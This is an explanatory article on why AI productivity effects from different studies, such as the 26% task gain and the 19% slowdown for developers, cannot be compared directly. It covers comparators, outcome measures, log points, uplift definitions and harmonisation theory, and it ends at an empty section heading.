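# Comparing AI productivity effects across studies: why setting one study's result against another's can mislead

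## What a treatment effect is, and how one study's effect becomes a benchmark for another

Studies of AI and productivity measure how much more work people get done, or how much faster they do it, when they have tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Since 2022, economists, software researchers and AI companies have run dozens of these studies in customer support, consulting, medicine and, most often, programming. Most report a percentage, and readers tend to compare the percentages directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly overview of the field, lists three in a single sentence: a 50% gain for marketing output, 26% for software developers and 14% to 15% for customer-support staff.

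In an experiment at three companies, Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, found that developers using an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Commentators quote both of these well-known percentages as the effect of AI on developers, and the two figures appear to contradict each other. Whether they do depends on what each one measures, which takes a few statistical terms to explain.

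### Measuring an effect

A treatment effect is the difference between an outcome with the AI tool and the same outcome without it, for the same people or tasks. If a new employee needs 60 minutes to write up a client meeting unaided and 45 minutes with the tool, the treatment effect is 15 minutes saved, or a 25% fall in time. Becker and colleagues wrote theirs as a ratio:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

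On this scale −25% means that tasks take a quarter less time, and +19% means that they take 19% more.

A person can write up a given meeting for the first time only once, so researchers can observe only one part of the ratio for any one task. They estimate the other part from a control group, the people or tasks that go without the tool. In the example, the control group is the half of the office that carries on as before.

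The control group has to resemble the group with the tool, and the standard way to arrange that is random assignment, such as flipping a coin for each employee. In the experiments that Cui and colleagues analysed, the companies gave a random subset of developers access to the assistant. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned tasks instead of people. Each of 16 developers listed real tasks waiting on a software project and predicted how long each would take, and a simulated coin toss then decided which tasks allowed AI. The same developers therefore appear on both sides of the comparison.

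In an observational study, researchers don't control who uses the tool. An office might compare employees who chose to install an AI assistant with those who never did. If the first group is faster, the assistant may be the reason, or quick and curious employees may be more likely to install new software. Some designs reduce this problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and compared how work changed around each firm's adoption date, though the firms still chose those dates themselves.

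Even a well-run experiment gives a slightly different answer each time it is repeated, because the people and tasks differ. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If the office repeated its trial with forty other employees, the average saving might be five minutes higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above, so a saving of 15 minutes with a standard error of 5 gives an interval of roughly 5 to 25 minutes. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

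Cui and colleagues give a standard error of 10.3 percentage points for their 26% increase, which puts the confidence interval at about 6% to 46% more tasks. For the 19% slowdown, the interval is 2% to 39% more time, according to METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation that ran the trial. That means 2% to 28% fewer tasks an hour, if the tasks stay the same size. The two ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance, and does not show how the tool would perform for other people, in another workplace or a year later.

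### Two things called "baseline"

Researchers use the word "baseline" in two senses, and mixing them up causes much confusion. One is the comparator, which is what the control group had in place of the AI tool. This might be nothing, web search, an older AI tool, or AI working alone. The other is the starting level, which is the output or time without the tool, from which researchers calculate a percentage change.

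Suppose the tool in the invented office takes 15 minutes off writing up any meeting, compared with working unaided. Unaided, new employees need an hour and experienced ones need half an hour. The firm also has an older AI tool, which cuts new employees' time to 50 minutes.

| Who writes the summary | What the control group had | Control group's time | Time with the new tool | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
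| New employees | Nothing | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | −25% |
| New employees | The older AI tool | 50 minutes | 45 minutes | −10% |
| Experienced employees | Nothing | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | −50% |

The tool is the same in every row. Only the comparator changes between the first and second rows, and the effect shrinks from 25% to 10%. Between the first and third rows, the comparator stays the same but the starting level halves, so the same 15-minute saving is twice as large in percentage terms. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that three different products were tested, or that the tool helps experts more, although both groups save 15 minutes per summary.

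*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running list of studies by the economist Alex Imas, includes a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported breast cancer screening or to the standard Swedish procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI group needed 61,248 readings and the standard group 109,692, a fall of 44%. If one radiologist had read each scan, as is usual in the United States, the standard group would have needed only about 53,000 readings, and the same AI system would have raised the workload by roughly 15%. (It would probably also have found more cancers than a lone reader, which is a separate outcome.) The 44% is a sound result about replacing double reading, but it does not apply to a hospital that reads each scan once.

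### Borrowing another study's number

A literature benchmark is an effect from an earlier study that researchers compare a new result with. AI developers use "benchmark" differently, to mean a set of test problems for scoring models. Researchers use literature benchmarks in three main ways.

The most common use of a benchmark is to call a new effect large or small. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on a coding task with or without AI features. They began by citing what they called a much-discussed trial of GitHub Copilot, in which Peng and colleagues had found a speed increase of 56%. Their own estimate, a 21% reduction in time, looks modest next to 56%. Becker and colleagues likewise compared their slowdown with the 56%, the 21% and a group of workplace studies with output gains of 14% to 51%, and they warned that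 those studies used artificial tasks or outcomes that AI could inflate.

Even careful authors can easily get such comparisons wrong. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, notes in the caption to its results table that the 26% and the 19% "measure different quantities", but its text describes Cui and colleagues as "roughly" halving the Copilot figure. The Copilot figure is a 56% fall in time per task, while theirs is a 26% rise in completed tasks. A 56% fall in time per task lets someone complete about 2.3 times as many tasks in an hour, a gain of well over 100%. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each. Cui and colleagues' effect is therefore less than half the Copilot effect on either scale, and on the time scale it matches the Google estimate.

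The review makes a second mistake, with a minus sign. METR repeated its trial in late 2025 and estimated that AI changed the time taken by the ten returning developers by −18%, a speedup, with an interval from −38% to +9%. METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and stayed away or held back tasks. The review lists the first result, a slowdown, as −19% and the second as −18%, and so describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged" when it had gone from a slowdown to a speedup.

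Researchers also use earlier results to validate new methods. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) introduced a way of measuring time savings without an experiment. Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional alone. The average estimated saving was about 80%. Anthropic checked the method on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, where Claude's estimates ranked the tasks by length almost as well as developers' own forecasts did (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50, where 1 is a perfect ordering). This check tested Claude's estimates of how long people take on their own, but not its estimates of how long tasks take with Claude.

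Anthropic compared its estimated time saving with earlier trials, which it listed as finding time savings of "56%, 40%, 26%, 14%" and even negative ones. It suggested that the trials found smaller savings because they tested older models, or that its own estimate was higher because its method misses the work people do after the chat ends. But the 26% matches the rise in completed tasks from Cui and colleagues, and the 14% matches the rise in issues resolved per hour from a study of customer-support agents in Imas's list. Converted from output gains to time savings, these would be about 21% and 12%, so Anthropic's estimate is further above the trial results than its list suggests.

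The third use is as an input to a forecast. Economists estimate the effect of AI on a whole economy by multiplying the time saved on each task by that task's share of all wages, then adding up the results. A table in *AI Economics* (2026), an online comparison of two such forecasts, shows that the economist Daron Acemoglu used speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.6 times from randomised experiments of 2022 and 2023, while Anthropic used speed-ups of 9 to 12 times from Claude conversations of late 2025. Both forecasts cover a little under a fifth of the wage bill. Any mismatch in the borrowed number carries through to the final growth rate, where readers are unlikely to notice it.

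### Five ways in which two studies can differ

- The people can differ: Cui and colleagues saw larger gains among less experienced developers, and an OECD working paper, *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship*, concludes that the effect depends on the user's experience and the task.
- The comparator can differ: Becker and colleagues barred generative AI from the control tasks but allowed search engines, while an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in Imas's list gave the control group a standard business guide.
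- The outcome measure, the quantity that a study counts as productivity, can differ: when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work.
- The date can differ, and with it the tool: the Copilot trial tested a model two generations older than the ones Becker and colleagues tested in 2025.
- The chance of being published can differ: *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) raises the possibility that favourable results, particularly those of companies that sell the tools, more often reach print and publicity.

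Of the five, the outcome measure is the best documented. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with a typical paper using about five. Task time alone was reported in seconds, in minutes, as a percentage change and as a rating on an agreement scale. They concluded that even closely related findings can usually be compared by direction (faster or slower) but seldom by size. The choice of measure can also change what a study finds. Chen and Stratton found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but that the gain did not fully carry through to firms' software output. For AI agents, this was because code review became the bottleneck.

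The studies behind the 26% and 19% figures differ in participants, outcome measure and date. *The AI Productivity Measurement Problem*, a short paper comparing the two, attributes the contradiction to the outcome measure, since one study counted tasks and the other timed them. That may be right, because developers who split one change into two smaller ones complete more tasks without working any faster. Becker and colleagues raise this objection to counting output. But the developers in the slowdown trial also knew their projects unusually well, with an average of five years' experience on them, and used newer tools. The studies collected in *Vibe Coding* cannot separate these explanations, because none of them varied the generation of the AI model while holding developer experience and task difficulty constant.

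## Theory: when two effects measure the same thing

The studies behind the 19% slowdown and the 26% increase differ in several ways. In *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, Slough and Tyson (2025) worked out what a reader can conclude from comparing such studies. Their examples come from elections and public health, but the argument applies to any two studies that compare a treatment with a control.

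### The parts of a study

In their framework a study has three parts:

- The measurement strategy is the researcher's choice of an outcome and of a way to measure it, such as minutes per task.
- The contrast is the pair of conditions that the study compares, treatment and control. It therefore includes the comparator.
- The setting is the people and their surroundings, including the date. The version of an AI tool usually comes with the date, so it is simplest to count it here.

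A study's design consists of its measurement strategy and its contrast. In the Swedish screening trial, the measurement strategy was to count scan readings, the contrast was AI-supported screening against double reading, and the setting was Sweden's screening programme at the time.

The design matters because a single cause can have many measurable effects. Slough and Tyson (2024) point out in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* that different doses of the same treatment produce different effects, and that a treatment can change one outcome a lot and another hardly at all. An AI tool that people are allowed to use for one task a day is a smaller dose than one they are allowed to use for everything.

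Each combination of design and setting has a true effect, which Slough and Tyson call the study's target. In slightly simplified notation, the effect that researchers measure is

e = τ(D | θ) + ε

where D is the design, θ is the setting, τ is the true effect and ε is chance error. Two studies are "target-equivalent" if their true effects are equal. They are harmonised if they have the same design, even when their settings differ. The gap between two measured effects then has three sources:

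e₁ − e₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂) + [τ(D₁ | θ₁) − τ(D₁ | θ₂)] + [τ(D₁ | θ₂) − τ(D₂ | θ₂)]

The ε terms are chance. The bracket in the middle is the setting difference: how much the true effect changes when the same design moves from one setting to another. The last bracket is the design difference: how much the true effect changes when researchers in the same setting switch from one design to the other. Slough and Tyson's own names for these are "target discrepancy" and "artifactual discrepancy". (They print a minus sign before the design difference, but their definitions give a plus.)

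The invented office shows how the pieces combine. The table adds one fact, that experienced employees can write up a meeting in 20 minutes with the older AI tool.

| Who takes part | New tool against no tool | New tool against the older tool |
|---|---|---|
| New employees | 60 → 45 minutes (25% saved) | 50 → 45 minutes (10% saved) |
| Experienced employees | 30 → 15 minutes (50% saved) | 20 → 15 minutes (25% saved) |

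Suppose one team of researchers tests a tool on new employees, comparing it with no tool, and another team tests it on experienced employees, comparing it with an older tool. Compared with no tool, it saves new employees 25% of their time and experienced employees 50%. Comparing it with the older tool instead lowers the saving for experienced employees by 25 percentage points, so both teams report 25%. The difference in setting (which employees are tested) and the difference in design (what the tool is compared with) cancel out, and a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the tool helps everyone equally.

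Slough and Tyson proved that, except in rare coincidences, two studies have the same true effect only if their designs match and the effect is the same in both settings.

Subtracting a standard amount to correct for the comparator is risky because the right amount can differ between groups. In the table, switching to the older tool as comparator lowers the effect by 15 points among new employees and by 25 among experienced ones.

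### What a gap can reveal

A statistical test can show that a gap between two effects is unlikely to be due to chance, but it cannot show how much of the gap comes from the setting and how much from the design. Slough and Tyson give the example of two experiments in rural Uganda in which communities monitored their local health workers. The original experiment, in 2004, raised vaccination rates among young children by 2.01 standard deviations, a huge effect. A larger repeat a decade later found an increase of 0.05 standard deviations. The gap is almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

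Healthcare in Uganda may have improved in the meantime, leaving the programme less to add. But the researchers who repeated the experiment also worked through different local partners, and they measured outcomes after 8 and 20 months instead of 12. If we assume that the designs match, the gap is evidence that Uganda changed, but if we assume that the programme works equally well everywhere, we have to conclude that the designs differ. The two results don't favour either assumption, so we can learn about the settings from a gap between two effects only if the studies are harmonised.

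Researchers can separate the two sources by running the same design in a new setting, or two designs in the same setting. For the 26% and the 19%, they might time individual tasks at the three companies, or count the tasks that open-source developers complete each week.

Studies can be harmonised without being identical. Two outcome measures count as the same if a fixed formula converts one into the other, whatever the treatment or setting. Minutes and hours meet this condition, but lines of code and pull requests (the packages of code changes that developers submit for review) do not, because AI can change how much code goes into each pull request.

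One practical limit of the theorem is that it does not show how much a difference in design will change the effect. Slough and Tyson assume that almost any change of design changes the true effect at least slightly, and they leave it to future research to establish how close two designs must be for their effects to be close. A trial that allows ten more minutes per task may still be a good benchmark, but a trial with a different comparator may be a poor one, as the office example shows.

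### Comparing only the direction

Effect sizes are hard to compare across studies, and comparing only directions, as Wittig and colleagues suggested for studies of coding assistants, can mislead too. Slough and Tyson proved that studies with different designs can disagree about whether a treatment helps or harms even if it works in the same direction in every setting. A disagreement in sign shows that the direction differs between settings only when the studies are harmonised.

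In the Swedish screening trial, for example, the AI system saved work compared with double reading but would have added work compared with single reading. The direction would change in the same way for any system that needs between about 53,000 readings (one radiologist per scan) and 110,000 (two). Slough and Tyson call this kind of region the "sign-flip" set. A system that needed only 20,000 readings would save work in both comparisons, so the direction of effects is safer to compare across studies when the effects are large.

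Comparing a study that found a significant effect with one that found "no effect", as readers often do, does not test whether the two effects differ. METR's late-2025 estimate, an 18% fall in task time, was not statistically significant, yet it is very close to the 21% fall at Google.

### Why more studies can make matters worse

Adding studies reduces chance error because random errors tend to average out, but design differences are not random and do not average out in the same way. Slough and Tyson proved that adding studies with new designs to a comparison never shrinks the sign-flip set and can enlarge it. If someone added a screening trial whose control group used an older AI system that needed 40,000 readings, the range in which trials could find effects in opposite directions would widen to span 40,000 to 110,000 readings.

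Averaging studies that measure different effects causes a similar problem. Suppose that the office tool saves 25% against no tool and 10% against the older tool, and that every study has a standard error of 10 percentage points. On average, one study of each kind gives a combined estimate of 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 31%, which contains both true effects. With five studies of each kind, the estimate is still 17.5% on average, but the interval narrows to about 11% to 24% and contains neither. The extra studies make the estimate more precise, but 17.5% is not the true saving in either comparison.

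### Converting between time and output

Some differences between outcome measures are only differences in units, and arithmetic can remove them. If a tool cuts the time for a task by a share s, work that used to take an hour now takes 1 − s hours, so 1/(1 − s) times as much work fits into an hour:

output gain = 1/(1 − s) − 1

The reverse conversion, from an output gain g to a time saving, is g/(1 + g). *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives some examples: a 10% time saving makes someone 1.11 times as fast, a 50% saving twice as fast and an 80% saving five times as fast. The two scales are close for small effects but differ widely for large ones. Going from an 80% time saving to a 90% saving doubles output.

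For the four programming results that the introduction discussed, the conversions are as follows.

| Result as reported | Time per task | Output per hour | Output in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less time (GitHub Copilot experiment) | −55.8% | +126% | +82 |
| 21% less time (Google experiment) | −21% | +27% | +24 |
| 26% more tasks (three companies) | −21% | +26% | +23 |
| 19% more time (open-source developers) | +19% | −16% | −17 |

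Even specialists can confuse a change in time with a change in output per hour. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) mentions the slowdown trial in passing and describes its result as a 19% fall in productivity. The trial found that tasks took 19% longer, which means output per hour fell by 16%. The error is small here, but it grows with the size of the effect. If tasks take twice as long, output per hour falls by 50%, not 100%.

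The formula works only if the tasks stay the same size and people work the same hours. If the developers with AI had worked longer hours, the 26% would convert to a smaller time saving.

The tool also has to speed up all of the work being measured. If developers spend a quarter of their week on the kind of task that takes 55.8% less time, and nothing else changes, their total working time falls by only 14%. That is an output gain of 16% for the week, compared with 126% for the task. An experiment on a single task and a workplace study of weekly output can therefore report very different effects for the same tool and people.

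### Log points

Ordinary percentages have an awkward property: a rise and a fall of the same size do not cancel. If output rises by 25% and then falls by 20%, it is back where it started, though the percentages add up to +5%. Log points avoid this. A change in log points is

100 × ln(new ÷ old)

where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that turns multiplication into addition. A 25% rise is +22.3 log points and a 20% fall is −22.3, so they add up to zero. For small changes log points and percentages almost agree, and a 5% rise is 4.9 log points.

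Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia showed in 1985 that the log change is the only measure of relative change that is symmetric, additive and normed. Symmetric means that swapping "before" and "after" changes only the sign. Additive means that successive changes add up to the total change. Normed means that the measure matches the ordinary percentage change when changes are very small. Cole and Altman (2017), in *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms*, regret that logarithms make non-statisticians uncomfortable.

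Log points are especially useful for productivity studies because a time saving and the matching output gain have the same size with opposite signs. The Copilot result, for example, is −82 log points of time and +82 log points of output. In log points, the Copilot effect is 3.5 times as large as the effect at the three companies, whether measured in time or output. In percentages, it is 2.7 times as large for time savings and 4.9 times as large for output gains.

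Log points also make distances easy to interpret. The 26% gain and the 19% slowdown are about 40 log points apart, which means the ratio of output with AI to output without it is 1.5 times as large for the gain as for the slowdown. Confidence intervals often become more symmetric too. The slowdown's interval of 2% to 39% more time becomes 2 to 33 log points, with the estimate of 17 in the middle.

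Log points solve only the problem of units. The same 15-minute saving is 29 log points for a new employee who would otherwise take an hour and 69 for an experienced one who would otherwise take half an hour. Zero also has no logarithm, which is a problem for studies of people who complete nothing in some weeks.

### Averages of percentages

Two studies can use the same units and still report different effects from identical data if they average it differently. Demirer and colleagues explain this in a footnote about developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. One developer goes from 1 commit (a saved batch of code changes) a week to 2 after adopting an AI tool, and another goes from 100 to 110. Their individual gains of 100% and 10% average to 55%, but their combined commits rise from 101 to 112, a gain of about 11%.

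(The footnote gives the smaller figure as 5%. It divides the average change, 5.5 commits, by the two developers' combined starting total of 101. Dividing by their average starting level of 50.5 gives 11%.)

Both numbers are correct. The 55% is the average of developers' individual percentage changes, while the 11% is the change in their total output, which is what an employer or economic forecaster usually wants to know. Demirer and colleagues report averages of individual percentages, partly because totals are noisy when some developers make hundreds of commits a week and others make one. They also found larger effects among less active developers, so total commits probably rose by less than the averages suggest. Those averages therefore need adjusting before they can serve as a benchmark for a study of a company's total output.

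### Three measures of uplift

The conversions so far assume that people do the same work with AI as they would do without it. In practice, people who can suddenly do some tasks much faster tend to do more of them. METR therefore distinguishes three measures of "uplift", its word for the effect of AI on productivity:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the tasks of a typical day before AI take without AI than with it.
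- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks that people choose once AI is available.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable the day's work becomes when people can rearrange their tasks.

METR's example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour without AI, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

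With AI, the old day's work would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours instead of 8, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%. Uplift in value lies between the two, and depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

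The value gain has to be between 33% and 50%. With AI, the engineer could repeat the old day's work in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything, which would be worth 33% more. The engineer would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much, so the gain is at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in eight hours, but chose the old mix instead. The old day must therefore be worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so the gain is at most 50%.

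The range widens when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes one hour. The engineer again spends half the day on each, and goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each. Uplift on old tasks is +67%, because they take 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it. Uplift on new tasks is +200%, because they would take 24 hours without AI and take 8 with it. Uplift in value is +124% by the square-root formula, and a study could honestly report any of these three figures.

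Statisticians who measure inflation have a very similar problem. When prices change, shoppers buy different things, so the measured change in the cost of living depends on whether statisticians price the old shopping basket (the Laspeyres index) or the new one (the Paasche index). Konüs proved in 1924 that the true change lies between the two. In METR's version, hours replace prices and the day's tasks replace the basket. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics.

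### When the ranking holds

The ranking of old tasks, value and new tasks depends on people dividing their time to maximise the value of their work and knowing how much AI speeds up each task. Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

METR lists several ways in which these assumptions fail in real workplaces. People may misjudge where AI helps, or spend time on AI now in order to learn it for later. Employers may not reward the most valuable work. The boundaries between tasks are also often unclear. Misjudgement is a serious possibility, because the developers in the slowdown trial believed AI had sped them up by about 20%.

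A variation on METR's example shows how misjudgement can reverse the ranking. Suppose AI makes each pull request take an hour and a quarter instead of an hour, but the engineer believes AI is faster and spends six hours of the day on pull requests. The day's output is now 2 documents and 4.8 pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 9, a loss of 11%, and uplift on new tasks is 6.8 ÷ 8, a loss of 15%. By the square-root formula, the value of the day falls by 23%, more than either loss.

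Different kinds of study tend to measure different things. If a survey asks people how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI, it measures uplift on new tasks. That may partly explain why respondents to METR's survey reported a threefold gain in speed but a much smaller gain in value. METR had expected this pattern, but self-reports alone cannot confirm the explanation.

Trials that time a list of tasks come closer to measuring uplift on old tasks, but only if participants would have chosen the same tasks before AI. METR suspects that the tasks in its 2025 trials fell somewhere between the old mix and the new one. Cunningham adds that this shift in tasks makes trials hard to compare over time, because participants may bring different tasks when a trial is repeated a year later with the same instructions.

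The size of the problem depends on how large the speed-up is and on when researchers measure how people divide their time. Cunningham calculated the gain in total output when AI makes some tasks five times faster and those tasks take up 10% of working time. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for another.

| How easily the faster work replaces other work | Gain if the 10% is the share before AI | Gain if the 10% is the share after AI |
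|---|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 12% | 26.2% |
| Enough to keep time shares constant (elasticity 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

The same fivefold speed-up and 10% share can thus mean a gain of 8.7% or 40%. The choice hardly matters for small speed-ups. For example, when AI makes half of all work 1.1 times as fast, every combination in the table gives a gain of about 5%.

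### Tasks that people do only because AI made them cheap

The gap between uplift on new tasks and the gain in value is widest for work that nobody would have done without AI. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", as if AI had made a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota. One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps once Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could write a working one in a single attempt. Each app would have taken months without AI and now takes minutes, so uplift on new tasks is enormous. But he had not thought the apps worth building before, which suggests that they are worth little to him. Cunningham and Whitfill show that in such cases uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

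Cunningham compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People who spent almost nothing on gold before would seem to gain almost nothing. If they then spend 1% of their income on cheap gold, the machine seems to have doubled their income, because everything they now buy would have cost about twice as much at the old prices. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much better off they are.

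Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work backwards from such a number, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI does not help with the other half, and that time shares stay constant, as in the third row of the table above. Under these assumptions, research output per person rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With an elasticity of 0.5 or 2 instead, the factor is still between 2.75 and 2.91.

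The count of code is a bigger source of doubt. In the slowdown trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% interval). If Anthropic's code is wordier by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. It would drop further if staff write a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples of such code from METR include a diagram of a project's dependencies and a complete rework of its statistics for a single check. He still thinks a gain above 2 is likely, and puts his central estimate at about 2.5.

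In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two. That estimate is for the pace of research, which depends on computing power as well as on people, so it can be lower than the gain in researchers' output. To account for this, Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the gain in researchers' output to the power 0.55 and so turns a factor of 2.8 into about 1.8. Eight times the code, 2.8 times the output per researcher and 1.8 times the pace of research could therefore all describe the same company at about the same time.

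## Laboratory experiments: what the control group had

In a laboratory experiment, researchers choose the task, the tool and what the control group has. Readers often overlook these choices when they quote the result as a benchmark.

### Three early experiments

The 56% figure for GitHub Copilot comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and gave 45 of them Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex model. Timing ended when the code passed twelve automatic checks. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a 55.8% reduction.

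The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, which means between 27% more output per hour and about nine times as much. The low end equals the 21% saving in Google's experiment, so chance may account for part of the gap between the two results. The control group could search the web and use Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The 55.8% saving is therefore measured against programmers who had the ordinary tools of 2022.

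Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023 and gave each of them two writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the other half signed up for an unrelated document editor so that both groups had to complete a sign-up. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less. Graders who did not know who had used ChatGPT scored the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher. If ChatGPT had no effect, differences this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

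In this experiment, between 10% and 20% of the control group used ChatGPT anyway, and 20% of the treatment group did not use it, so the 40% figure understates the effect of using the tool.

The largest early experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, compared consultants working without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and with GPT-4 after an introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe. The control group needed 84 minutes to reach the last task. GPT-4 cut that time by 28% (interval roughly 22% to 34%), and GPT-4 with the introduction cut it by 22% (17% to 28%). Consultants with AI also completed 12% more tasks, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

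The other half of the consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but details in the interview notes showed that it was wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4 the share fell to 70.6%, and with GPT-4 and the introduction to 60%. The confidence intervals for these falls are about 3 to 24 and 14 to 35 percentage points. The average fall was 19 percentage points, or about 23% of the control group's 84.5%, though the paper's summary describes it as "19% less likely".

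On the same task, consultants with AI finished 18% to 30% sooner, and graders rated their arguments as more coherent. Measuring only speed or persuasiveness would have shown a gain.

Much better models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. In a 2025 experiment described below, the strongest models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 on professional tasks where people working alone averaged 3.5. In 2026, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read hundreds of scientific papers and extract their statistics. A second AI system checked the figures from 30 of the papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. A model that can do this would probably also notice the details in the interview notes. The early effects are best read as a record of what older models did, although the comparator problems remain.

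### One group, several comparators

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results on a seven-point scale. For analytical and writing tasks, they also graded answers the models produced on their own.

People working alone received an average grade of 3.5, and people working with AI received 4.3. The average for people with AI hardly changed with the model they used, but the models' own grades ranged from 3.3 to 3.7 for the weakest and from 5 to 6 for the strongest. The effect of AI assistance therefore depends on whether people with AI are compared with people alone or with the model alone.

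| What people with AI (grade 4.3) are compared with | Comparator's grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 | +0.8 |
| People with an older, weaker model | about 4.3 | about 0 |
| The weakest models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
| The strongest models alone | 5 to 6 | −0.7 to −1.7 |
| The better of people alone and the weakest models alone | 3.5 to 3.7 | +0.6 to +0.8 |
| The better of people alone and the strongest models alone | 5 to 6 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

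The relevant row depends on the decision. An employer considering buying a tool for staff who have none needs the comparison with people working without AI. An employer who already pays for an older model needs the comparison with that model, and one considering handing the task entirely to AI needs the comparison with AI alone.

Merali suggests that people can improve work that is slightly better than their own, but lower the quality of much better work towards their own level. If so, their edits cost them money, because a grade of 5 or more earned a $15 bonus and an unedited answer from the strongest models would usually have qualified. Another possible explanation is that participants described the task to the model less fully than Merali did. The grades alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

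Noy and Zhang saw a milder version of the same pattern. People who used ChatGPT did better work in less time than people who worked without it, but their work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output, which the graders also scored. A third of the treatment group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and those who did edit were active for only about three minutes after pasting it in.

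The measured effect of AI is smaller when the control group can search the web than when it has no help. Suppose Peng and colleagues had banned web searches and the control group had needed 200 minutes instead of 161. The same 71 minutes with Copilot would then count as a 64% saving instead of 56%. Many search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links, so a control group with "web search" in 2026 has some AI help.

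The measured effect also shrinks when the control group has an older AI tool, as in the invented office, and such control groups are becoming hard to avoid. Two months after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 27% of their control group reported having used ChatGPT at work in the previous week. When control groups "work as usual" and their usual work includes AI, trials can find smaller effects even as the tools improve.

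### Augmentation and synergy

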